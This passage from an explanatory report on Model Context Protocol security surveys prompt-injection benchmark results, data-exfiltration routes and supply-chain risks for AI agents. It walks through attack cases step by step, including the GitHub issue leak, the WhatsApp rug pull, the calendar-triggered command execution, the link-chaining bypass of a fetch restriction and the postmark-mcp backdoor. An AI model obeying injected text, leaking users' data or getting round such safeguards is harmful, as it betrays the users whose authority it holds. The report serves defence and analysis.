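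*When the Manual Lies* reports even higher rates, and lenient scoring does not explain them. Liu and colleagues ran 32 tool-poisoning cases five times on each of eight models, and counted an attack as successful only if it left a trace in an isolated test environment, such as a new file or a server log entry. Average success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, before the Claude models that did best in the later study, which may help explain the higher rates. The attacks may also have been more persuasive.

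In the same tests, the agents also completed the user's own request more than 90% of the time, so a user would often have had no reason to suspect anything. Hostile text worked more often in the description of a tool the agent already had (95.2%) than in that of a newly added one (82.8%). Liu and colleagues saw some agents notice the damage afterwards and undo it without being asked, which could help with a deleted file but not with data that has already been sent out.

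MCPTox, a benchmark first released in 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, it tested 20 agents with tools from 45 real MCP servers and found attack success rates of up to 72.8%. It counted the calls a model intended to make, whether or not software carried them out. Because 72.8% is the highest rate for any single agent, the comparable figure is Amazon Nova Pro's 49.7%, not the overall average of 22.9%.

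In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to isolate the effect of MCP itself. They gave three models the same tools in two ways, through MCP servers and as functions that the application called directly, and used the same hostile texts in both set-ups. Across 847 attack scenarios in all, the attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% with it.

| Test | Models | What counted as success | Success rate |
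|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18, mostly recent | A hostile call that the agent sent, or a request at the attacker's address | 0.4% to 49.7% |
| MCPTox | 20 agents | A call that the model intended to make | Up to 72.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 8, from 2024 and 2025 | Physical traces in a test environment | 72.3% to 99.7% |
| Birhan and colleagues | 9, mostly recent | A specific event, or a language model's verdict | 44.3% to 81.6% |
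| Maloyan and Namiot | 3 older models | Success in adapted and new attack scenarios | 26.4% without MCP, 52.8% with it |

Maloyan and Namiot's result deserves some weight because a comparison within one study avoids most of the problems of comparing different benchmarks. The result may still overstate the protocol's effect. The gap was 16.6 percentage points for instructions in a resource, 23.7 for manipulated tool results and 41.6 for attacks that spread from one server to another. The range of 23–41% in the paper's abstract leaves out the smallest gap. The largest is the hardest to interpret because attacks between servers have no exact equivalent in an application without separate servers. Maloyan and Namiot tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with the original 2024 version of the protocol, so their result doesn't establish that MCP doubles the risk for a current model.

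Maloyan and Namiot also tested a simple defence, a standing instruction telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. It reduced the success rate of attacks between servers from 61.3% to 47.2%, but it still depended on the model following that instruction over the injected one.

### What the developers report

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which is closely related to Fable 5, had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the same card, gives success rates for attacks on coding agents of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. These attacks adapted to the model and were allowed 200 attempts per scenario.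 Resistance to injection through outside content improved again with the 5.1 models, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on their system card.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update to the company's system card. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. When the hostile text arrived through a tool, the rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of these indirect attacks. The rate for direct attacks alone therefore badly understates the risk for an agent connected to a mailbox.

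The independent tests of Google's models gave mixed results. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, had one of the lowest rates in the cross-framework study. In COPEX, Gemini 3.1 obeyed instructions in files in 14 of its 15 trials.

The same model's resistance to injection can also vary widely between environments. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Even the perfect score doesn't rule out a small failure rate, since a model that fails 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of resisting 200 independent attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that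 the model is reliable in other settings.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing, so the success rate of one attempt can give a false sense of safety. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. Claude Fable 5 has a rate of p = 0.4%, so the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.996^500, or about 13%. The attacker then has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% after 173 attempts. Against a model with a rate of 49.7%, five attempts give a 97% chance.

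The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose that 0.4% of all possible attacks always work on a certain model and the rest never do, so the measured success rate is 0.4%. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 500 times still has only a 0.4% chance of success, because every repeat has the same result as the first attempt, but one who picks 500 different attacks at random has about an 87% chance that at least one works.

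Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. The 93.5% agreement between the two runs of the cross-framework study suggests that repeating an identical attack usually gives the same result. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 also show that attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. According to VentureBeat, the actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In the remaining cases, every attempt evidently failed.

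Readers of a system card therefore need to know whether its percentage is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, at least one of 200 attempts will succeed in about 56% of scenarios. The model is much safer if that happens in only 0.41% of scenarios.

Dependence between attempts can also hurt the defender. Suppose a company runs 500 identical agents, each reading a different employee's mail, and someone sends them all the same message. If, at the extreme, an attack either always works or never does, there is a 99.6% chance that no agent obeys and a 0.4% chance that all 500 do. The expected number of compromised agents is two, the same as with independent attempts, but a mass compromise is far more likely.

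The calculation also assumes that the attacker picks attacks blindly. Attacks adapted to a published defence generally succeed much more often than the fixed attacks used to test it. Shaikh and Montaruli cite one adaptive method that succeeded 2.13 times as often.

### Claims that risk climbs with every server

Two widely repeated sets of figures suggest that each additional MCP server makes an agent much less safe. The two sets come from very different kinds of work.

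The claim that risk rises from 9% with one server to 92% with ten comes from the security company Pynt. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef checked whether popular servers offered a sensitive capability, such as access to files, and whether they took in content from untrusted sources. Pynt (2025) reported in its announcement that 72% had a sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% did both, which Yosef classed as high-risk. The 9% is therefore the share of servers that combine these two properties, although Pynt's announcement calls it an "exploitation risk".

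The figures for several servers are calculated. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article on the research, notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula, but a simple one reproduces the published points. Suppose someone picks n servers at random. The chance that the set includes at least one server with a sensitive capability and at least one with untrusted input is

1 − 0.78^n − 0.19^n + 0.06^n

Here 0.78 is the share of servers without untrusted input, 0.19 the share without a sensitive capability and 0.06 the share with neither. The formula gives 9% for one server, 36% for two, 52% for three, 71% for five and 92% for ten, which matches Pynt's curve. However, these shares are correct only if the 72%, 13% and 9% are three separate groups of servers. Pynt's wording suggests that the 9% are counted in both the 72% and the 13%. On that reading, the same method gives only 22% for two servers, 33%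 for three, 50% for five and 75% for ten.

Either version of the curve shows how often a random set of servers would contain both ingredients of an attack, but not how often an attack would work. That also depends on the model, the host and whether anyone attacks. In practice, people don't pick servers at random. Yosef successfully attacked some real configurations, and Pynt's *State of MCP Security* describes a case in which an email led an agent to run code. These cases confirm that the combination can be dangerous, but 92% is still not a measured rate of successful attacks.

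The other figure is a 78.3% attack success rate with five connected servers. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, credits it to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The article links to *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a guide by another security company, Cycode, which also credits Unit 42. But Unit 42's article on MCP describes three demonstrations against a coding assistant and contains no success rate.

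The number appears in *Breaking the Protocol*, where Maloyan and Namiot measured how the attack success rate changed as they connected more servers. The rate was 47.8% with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The paper cites Unit 42's work on a different point, which may be why the number was wrongly credited to Unit 42.

Unlike Pynt's curve, these rates were measured, but only under narrow conditions. The attacker already controlled one of the connected servers in every test, and the models were the same three older ones as in the rest of the study. The results support the view that a hostile server can do more when it shares a context with others, but they don't show how likely a user with five ordinary servers is to have a hostile one among them.

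## How private data gets out

An agent can follow an outsider's instructions without leaking any data. In most of the successful attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli counted, the planted secret was not shown to have reached the attacker's address. To steal data, an attacker also needs the agent to have access to private data and a way to send it out.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, used the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

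Prompt injection can steal private data only if the agent has access to that data, reads text from people the user doesn't trust, and can send data out. If any one of these conditions is missing, the theft fails even if the model obeys every injected word. An agent that reads strangers' email but can't send anything out might write a misleading summary, but it can't leak the mailbox. An agent that browses the web without access to private data has nothing worth stealing. If people the user trusts wrote everything in the context, including the tool descriptions, an outsider can't give the agent orders. Removing one condition protects only against theft, so an agent that can't send data out can still delete the user's files.

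Willison listed products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by closing the route through which the data left. A vendor can do this for its own product, but not for tools that a user combines from several sources, a practice MCP encourages. Even a single mail server may supply all three capabilities, since strangers can write to the mailbox, the mailbox holds private messages and the agent can send replies.

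People disagree about which capability to remove. In August 2025, the security company Zenity Labs showed that a customer's support ticket, copied automatically into the project tracker Jira, could lead the code editor Cursor to leak an access token. Cursor's developers advised users to connect only servers that handle trusted content. Willison considered that difficult because hostile text can get in through so many routes. He thinks it is generally easiest to remove the ways for data to leave.

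### The agent as a confused deputy

In these attacks, the outsider doesn't need the user's password, because the agent already has the user's authority. The outsider only has to get the agent to use that authority for the outsider's purposes. This makes the agent a "confused deputy", a term that goes back to an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy*, with some details changed. Tymshare had given a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, permission to write to a system directory, where it collected usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

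Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority separate. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use for each operation, but this soon proved too limited. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, a user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, so someone who can't write to the billing file can't pass it as the output file.

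An agent is harder to fix. Tymshare's programmers had written separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so they knew on whose behalf each piece acted. A model composes every call from its whole context, which may include text from the user, several server authors and any number of strangers, so the call itself doesn't reliably show whose instructions it carries out.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The rule would work without anyone having to recognise the attack, but it would rule out some useful work. A shop's agent could not look up an order in the company's records after reading a customer's complaint, unless the customer was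 entitled to see that order.

Red Hat points out that a tool server can also be a confused deputy if it uses its own broad privileges for a user who lacks them. But that is a fault in how the server handles logins and permissions.

### Five ways out

Willison calls the ways to get private data out "almost limitless", because any tool that can make a web request can send it out. Most of the published cases use one of five methods.

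| Way out | How the data leaves | How it compares with ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The agent sends an email or chat message from the user's account | The tool and the sender are the usual ones, and only the recipient or the content is wrong |
| Web request | The agent asks for a web page whose address contains the data | It resembles any other page visit, though the address may be long or unfamiliar |
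| Write to a shared place | The agent puts the data in a public code project or a shared document | The service and login are the usual ones, and only the audience is wrong for the content |
| Argument to the attacker's server | The agent fills in a field of a tool call | The user installed the server, so calls to it are expected, but there may be an extra call or field |
| Link or image | An application fetches a picture or link preview from an address containing the data | The fetch happens automatically and does not appear as a tool call |

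In all five cases, software that checks only whether the agent may use a given tool would probably not detect the leak. To do so, it would also have to check where the data came from and who will be able to read it.

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents send data to an attacker's server in the arguments of a tool call. In the tests, the attacker ran one of the connected servers, which offered a logging tool. A description on that server contained an instruction to call the tool after finishing the user's task and to include the user's request, the name of the server that had handled it, that server's response and the agent's own answer. The users' tasks themselves used other servers, for GitHub, PayPal, maps, market data and web browsing.

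Of the 20 pairings of four models with five servers, 18 worked well enough to test. Across these pairings, the agent made the extra logging call in 63% to 100% of runs, and the data logged in those runs was 77% to 96% accurate. In 16 of the 18 pairings, the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so the user would usually have received the expected answer. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind current ones. The host also had to allow the logging call without separate approval. Hu and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for instructions in tool descriptions. It flagged 86% of the harmless descriptions, probably because they also contain instructions for the model.

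An attacker who runs a server can also wait until a conversation contains something worth taking. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which a tool description has no visible effect until a chosen phrase or type of data appears in the conversation. The agent then forwards everything said so far. A user who tested the server for an afternoon might see only normal behaviour.

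Web requests are difficult to police because the choice of page can carry information. Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching tool so that the model could not make up an address containing private data. Claude could visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had got around this with a site full of links, where the sequence of links that Claude followed spelled out private data. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

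Private data can also leave through a legitimate service. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's address, but the address alone doesn't show whose account receives the files.

Images and link previews can leak data after an agent sends a message. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. In an attack that Willison described in May 2026, the email contained images hosted elsewhere, and opening it sent data to the attacker through the image requests. That data could include links for downloading the user's files. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* found a similar problem in a Slack server that Anthropic no longer maintains. Even when the agent posted only to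 a private channel, the automatic link preview could send data to an outside website.

### The GitHub MCP leak of May 2025

The code-hosting service GitHub publishes its own MCP server that lets an agent work on a user's projects. GitHub keeps each project in a public or private repository. Anyone with an account can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, demonstrated a leak using an account set up for the purpose. The account had a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal information. Its owner used Claude Desktop, running the Claude 4 Opus model, with GitHub's server connected and logged in. The researchers, playing the attacker, filed an issue on the game that contained instructions for an agent. The leak then took four steps:

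1. Untrusted text read: The user asked the agent to look at the open issues on the public repository, and the agent fetched them through GitHub's server, including the attacker's.
2. Private repository read: Following the instructions in the issue, the agent used the user's login to read the private repositories.
3. Public write: The agent wrote what it had found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's files, on the public repository.
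4. Disclosure: Anyone could now read the pull request. It gave details of the private repositories, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

A single trusted, logged-in server held the private data, delivered the attacker's text and provided the way out, so it supplied all three parts of the trifecta. The user had installed no suspicious software. Every call went to GitHub under a valid login, and each would have been unremarkable on its own, because developers routinely ask agents to read issues, open private code and propose changes. The data leaked because of the order of the calls and because people who could not read the source could read the destination.

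By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent at the second or third step. But Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A current model might well ignore the same issue, as the newest Claude models did with nearly all the attacks in the cross-framework study. A better model makes the agent less likely to move data from private to public repositories, but the agent is still able to do so.

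Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch, and that the protection had to come from the system around the agent. The NSA instead emphasises permissions, saying that users gave the tools blanket access to act for them across all their repositories when narrower access would have been enough. Its reference to "malicious or compromised tools" in this case is misleading, because the demonstration worked with GitHub's genuine server. Both organisations first recommend giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. Invariant Labs also proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session, which its own security product could enforce. Either measure would have blocked the second step of the attack.

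### What GitHub changed

GitHub has since added several protections, each of which affects a different step.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and block any call that contained one. This partly blocks the third step, but GitHub warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other kinds of data. The scan doesn't look for personal details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad, so the pull request in the demonstration would probably have gone through.

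In December, GitHub (2025) added two more measures aimed at the first step. It began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default, which doesn't stop instructions written in visible text. It also introduced Lockdown mode, an optional setting that withholds text in public repositories written by people without permission to change the code there. This would have kept the attacker's issue from reaching the model, but it also blocks legitimate bug reports from outsiders, which are often why a developer asks an agent to go through the issues.

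Users can also run the server in read-only mode, which removes the third step if no other connected tool can send data out. According to Model Context Protocol, about 17% of the server's users have this mode on.

Lockdown mode later turned out to have a flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), a security notice dated 25 June, explains that when several people shared one copy of the server over HTTP, it ran everyone's Lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. A check could therefore give the wrong answer for a second user, and Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* notes that this could let an outsider's text reach the model. In August 2026, Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) still described the mode as a setting for people who want to limit outsiders' text in public repositories. Someone who connects the server without changing its settings therefore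 still depends mainly on the model, the approval prompts and the limits on the login's access.

### The WhatsApp and calendar cases

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) had demonstrated a leak through WhatsApp the month before. In its first experiment, the user had connected a trusted WhatsApp server and a second server that belonged to the attacker. The second server offered a harmless tool until the user approved it, then changed the tool's description. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it followed the new description and sent the message to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached.

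The data left through the user's own WhatsApp account, so the app's encryption offered no protection. The agent didn't have to call the attacker's tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the message, but its window appeared to show only a short greeting. The rest was out of sight to the right, and the window didn't make it obvious that the user could scroll to see more. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which few people would check against their contacts.

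Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a hostile server. The attacker needed only the user's phone number to send a message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. This time the agent leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack somewhat harder to make work, perhaps because models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes the calendar case, a test from early 2026 in which the user had connected both a calendar server and a tool that runs commands on the computer. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. One Google Calendar event contained hostile instructions to download and run a program, and Claude carried them out.

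LayerX, a browser security company, showed that an outsider's program could run on the machine. LayerX did not steal any data, although a program with the user's full privileges could easily have done so. *Model Context Protocol* uses the case to illustrate the trifecta and calls the command tool the "linchpin". A tool that can run any command can both read private files and send them out, so the calendar only had to supply the attacker's text.

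Anthropic declined to change the product. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, a spokesperson says the attack works only if users have intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score and argued that calendar data should never pass automatically to a command tool without informed consent. Both points seem fair. The user granted each permission, but probably without considering what the permissions would allow together. LayerX's figure of more than 10,000 affected users is less convincing, because the attack requires a particular pair of tools and LayerX doesn't report how many people had both.

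### Demonstrations and real attacks

The GitHub, WhatsApp and calendar cases were all demonstrations by security researchers, although the NSA lists the first two under "real-world MCP security issues". New demonstrations appear often. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Much less is known about thefts from real victims.

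Google looked for real prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Gemini classify the results and checked the remaining pages by hand. Most of the injections they found were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data, and the one Google shows looked like a website owner's experiment. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

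These results probably understate the problem. The archive leaves out most social media and contains no private email, chat or calendar entries, and the search would miss unusually phrased instructions. But finding an injection on a page does not show that any agent obeyed it.

The security company Forcepoint, which also searched the live web, found injections designed to make agents send money through PayPal or to a donation page. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company saw evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

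In some large data thefts in 2026, attackers used AI agents as their own tools. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that criminals used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to carry out the attacks. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) covers a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. Neither case is evidence that someone tricked a victim's own assistant. Infosecurity Magazine has also reported on a malicious agent server said to have stolen emails. A server can do this in its own code without injecting any text.

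The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. An agent that leaks data typically uses a permitted tool and a valid login, and often finishes the user's task as well. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or only minimal ones, so a victim may have no record of the theft.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can disclose private data while trying to do what the user asked. This requires only two parts of the trifecta, access to private data and a way to send it out. No injected instructions are involved, so training a model to resist them does little to prevent this kind of disclosure.

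In the simplest case, an agent sends a tool more information than the tool needs. If a user asks for a restaurant near a hospital where they have an appointment, the search needs only a location and a time, but the agent may add the reason for the visit to get better results. Sending the city from a calendar entry to a weather server was a milder example. A tool that accepts only a postcode limits this more than one that accepts a free-text question, because the model can add background to the question. Medical information can end up in the server's logs even if its operator is honest.

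An agent can also carry data from one task into another. The NSA warns that long-lived or overlapping contexts can "leak, blend, or misalign across tasks". For example, a manager might use an agent to draft a letter about an employee's dismissal and then a public job advertisement. If both tasks share a conversation, the letter is still in the context when the agent writes the advertisement, and the model has to infer that the two should be kept separate. Starting a new conversation for each task keeps the letter out of the context, unless the host gives the model a memory of earlier conversations.

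The same kind of mixing can happen outside the model. The NSA notes that clients may share information freely with several servers, even unrelated ones, and that servers often reuse the same interface for different tasks without keeping the data separate. Data can also be exposed when a server's purpose changes. In the agency's example, a developer deploys a simple weather server without restrictions, and someone later adapts it to handle sensitive information about the people or equipment at each location. The lack of restrictions, which hardly mattered for weather forecasts, now exposes that information.

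Testing gives limited assurance against accidental leaks because the same request can lead to different tool calls. The NSA adds that even the timing of responses can change the outcome. An agent that sent only a city name in every test may, in real use, also send a client's name if an earlier message makes the name seem relevant.

The NSA doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. Even a low rate could matter, because accidental leaks grow with ordinary use, even without an attack. If, for example, one call in 1,000 contained a private detail the recipient should not have, a company whose 500 employees each prompted 40 calls a day would have about 20 such disclosures daily. Most would probably be trivial, and the company would have little reason to investigate any of them.

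Checking the data an agent sends can catch accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. GitHub describes its blocking of secrets as protection against inadvertent exposure, and it works the same way whether an access key ends up in a public issue through an attack or a model's mistake. Many access keys are easy to detect because they follow a recognisable format. A sentence about someone's health is harder to check because it has no fixed format, and whether the agent may send it depends on who will read it.

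## Tool servers as software that users install and update

Because a local tool server runs under the user's account, its code can read private files and send them out without any prompt injection. The server's author has this access from the start, and anyone who later gains control of its updates gets it too.

### What a local server can reach

Users often install a server with a one-line command that downloads a package from a public store, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and runs its code. A user who does this to connect an agent to Slack may not realize that they are also running a stranger's code. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that this code has all of the user's permissions, both during installation and each time the server starts. It can read documents, browser cookies and the access keys that many programs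 keep in their settings. Errico and colleagues, who work for security vendors, found that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar hosts did not isolate local servers by default.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers' *Security Policy* acknowledges that a malicious local server can run any code "by virtue of being run". The project's development kits carry messages between host and server but don't protect either program from the other.

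Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the exact start-up command in full, warn that it runs code on the user's system and get explicit approval. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a restricted environment. Few users could judge a server from its start-up command, because the command typically names a package without showing what the package does.

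### Flaws in honest software

An honest developer's mistake can give outsiders the same access. Two flaws from 2025 affected tools that many MCP developers used. Both are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and scored above 9 out of 10 for severity.

CVE-2025-6514 was a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets hosts built for local servers connect to remote ones. It let a hostile remote server run commands on the user's computer. The operator of a remote server normally has to go through the agent to reach the user's files, but this flaw let the operator bypass the agent. JFrog, a software company, rated the flaw's severity at 9.6 and listed versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. Version 0.1.16 fixed it. Errico and colleagues reported more than 437,000 downloads of the package, but only users who connected to a hostile server were in danger. MITRE's *OS command injection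 in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the CVE record for the flaw, listed no known exploitation as of 9 July 2025.

CVE-2025-49596 was a flaw in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers. According to its entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, one part of the Inspector accepted requests to start programs without checking who had sent them. A malicious website could exploit this through the developer's browser. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 and warns that an attacker could steal data, install a back door and move on to other machines on the network. Tenable, a security company, counted over 38,000 weekly downloads of the Inspector. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

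### The OX Security finding

In April 2026, OX Security published a broader criticism of how MCP applications start local servers. The host takes a command from its configuration and passes it to the development kit, which runs it. This is safe enough if the user wrote the configuration. But some applications let other people influence it, for example through a web form, and those people could then run commands on the machine running the application.

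OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that researchers ran commands on six live production platforms. It lists ten affected products, including the widely used LiteLLM, and marks three as patched at the time. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could run commands on the user's machine without any action by the user. OX Security also counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

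The 200,000 is an upper estimate, and OX Security demonstrated the problem on far fewer systems. The 150 million downloads are an even weaker guide to risk. OX Security says every developer who builds on the official kits inherits the exposure, but its advice concerns applications in which outside input reaches the start-up configuration. A person who types a command into their own settings file could have run the same command without MCP.

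OX Security repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol. According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and considered developers responsible for checking the input. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reported the same reply.

### Should the protocol or its implementers carry the burden?

OX Security proposed that the official kits start only commands from an approved list, or only those declared in a manifest, a file that states in advance what may run. Its main argument is that a change to the kits would reach every project that uses them, whereas OX Security had to make more than 30 separate disclosures to get individual projects fixed. Many developers also made similar mistakes, which suggests that warnings in the documentation weren't enough.

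The maintainers argue that the whole purpose of a local connection is to start a program. The development kit receives only a command, so it can't check whether the user or a stranger chose it, but the application's developer can. The maintainers' security policy therefore makes whoever runs local servers responsible for isolating them and reducing their privileges. The maintainers had similarly told Shaikh and Montaruli that reviewing tool calls was the host's job.

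The NSA calls for clearer MCP specifications and tells organisations to add their own security controls. It quotes the acknowledgement in MCP's documentation that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and it concludes that MCP's security depends heavily on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

OX Security probably overstates how much its proposal would achieve. It expects instant protection for every downstream project, but each project would first have to adopt the new kit. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had a list of permitted commands, and OX Security found a way around it. Still, a restrictive default would make developers decide which programs an outsider may start, which would have helped with several of the ten products. It would also break some installations and create extra work for people who write their own servers. Neither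 position helps a user who chooses to install a malicious package, because that user would approve its start-up command too.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, had published the code of its MCP server on GitHub. Another developer copied it and released it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to that developer's address.

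The agent wrote a correct call with the right recipient, and the server then added the hidden copy. A user who checked the call before approving it would have seen nothing unusual, and the emails would have leaked even if the model had resisted every prompt injection.

Koi put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week. It guessed that 20% of these were in active use, treated them as 300 organisations and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. This estimate is very rough, since several downloads may come from one organisation or from an automated system. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week, so Koi's estimate of continuing weekly use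 looks too high.

According to ThaiCERT, the altered version appeared on 17 September. OSV added it to a public list of malicious packages on 26 September (*Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)*, 2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that did not remove installed copies, which could go on sending emails to the same address. Postmark, which had no part in the package, told users to uninstall it, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

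### Changes after approval

Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server changes after a user or company has approved it and nobody asks for approval again. Rug pulls exist in other software too, but Errico and colleagues consider them especially dangerous with MCP because people who can't read code install servers themselves.

A server can change in three ways after approval:

- **New code.** A package update changes what the server does when the agent calls it, as with `postmark-mcp`. Many installations fetch the latest version automatically.
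- **New text.** The server sends a different tool description. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the NSA notes, the hostile server switched to its malicious description after its second use.
- **New tools.** The server adds a capability, which most hosts pass on to the agent automatically. Errico and colleagues give the example of a remote server that adds a tool for deleting code repositories.

The WhatsApp server did not need an update to change its description, because a program can contain both versions and switch between them. The operator of a remote server can also change its code at any time, and the user may have no way to tell.

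### When names collide

The name `postmark-mcp` was also misleading, because it matched that of the genuine project on GitHub. Errico and colleagues found a similar problem with Slack in late 2025. Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI offered `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, and nothing in the installation command showed that both were unofficial.

Software can confuse names as well. According to the NSA, some systems that coordinate MCP tools automatically look up a tool's name in a public registry or among the modules on the local machine. If two sources offer similar names, the system may load and run an attacker's code. This differs from the collision described earlier, in which Claude Desktop sent a call to the wrong server because it used whichever same-named tool had loaded last.

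HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns about tool collisions. The server gives agents access to stored passwords and keys, so a misdirected call could be especially damaging.

Packages, like tools, need longer identifiers that include the source. This means recording each package's store, publisher and version, and refusing to look for a substitute elsewhere if that exact package is missing.

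### What the official MCP Registry vouches for

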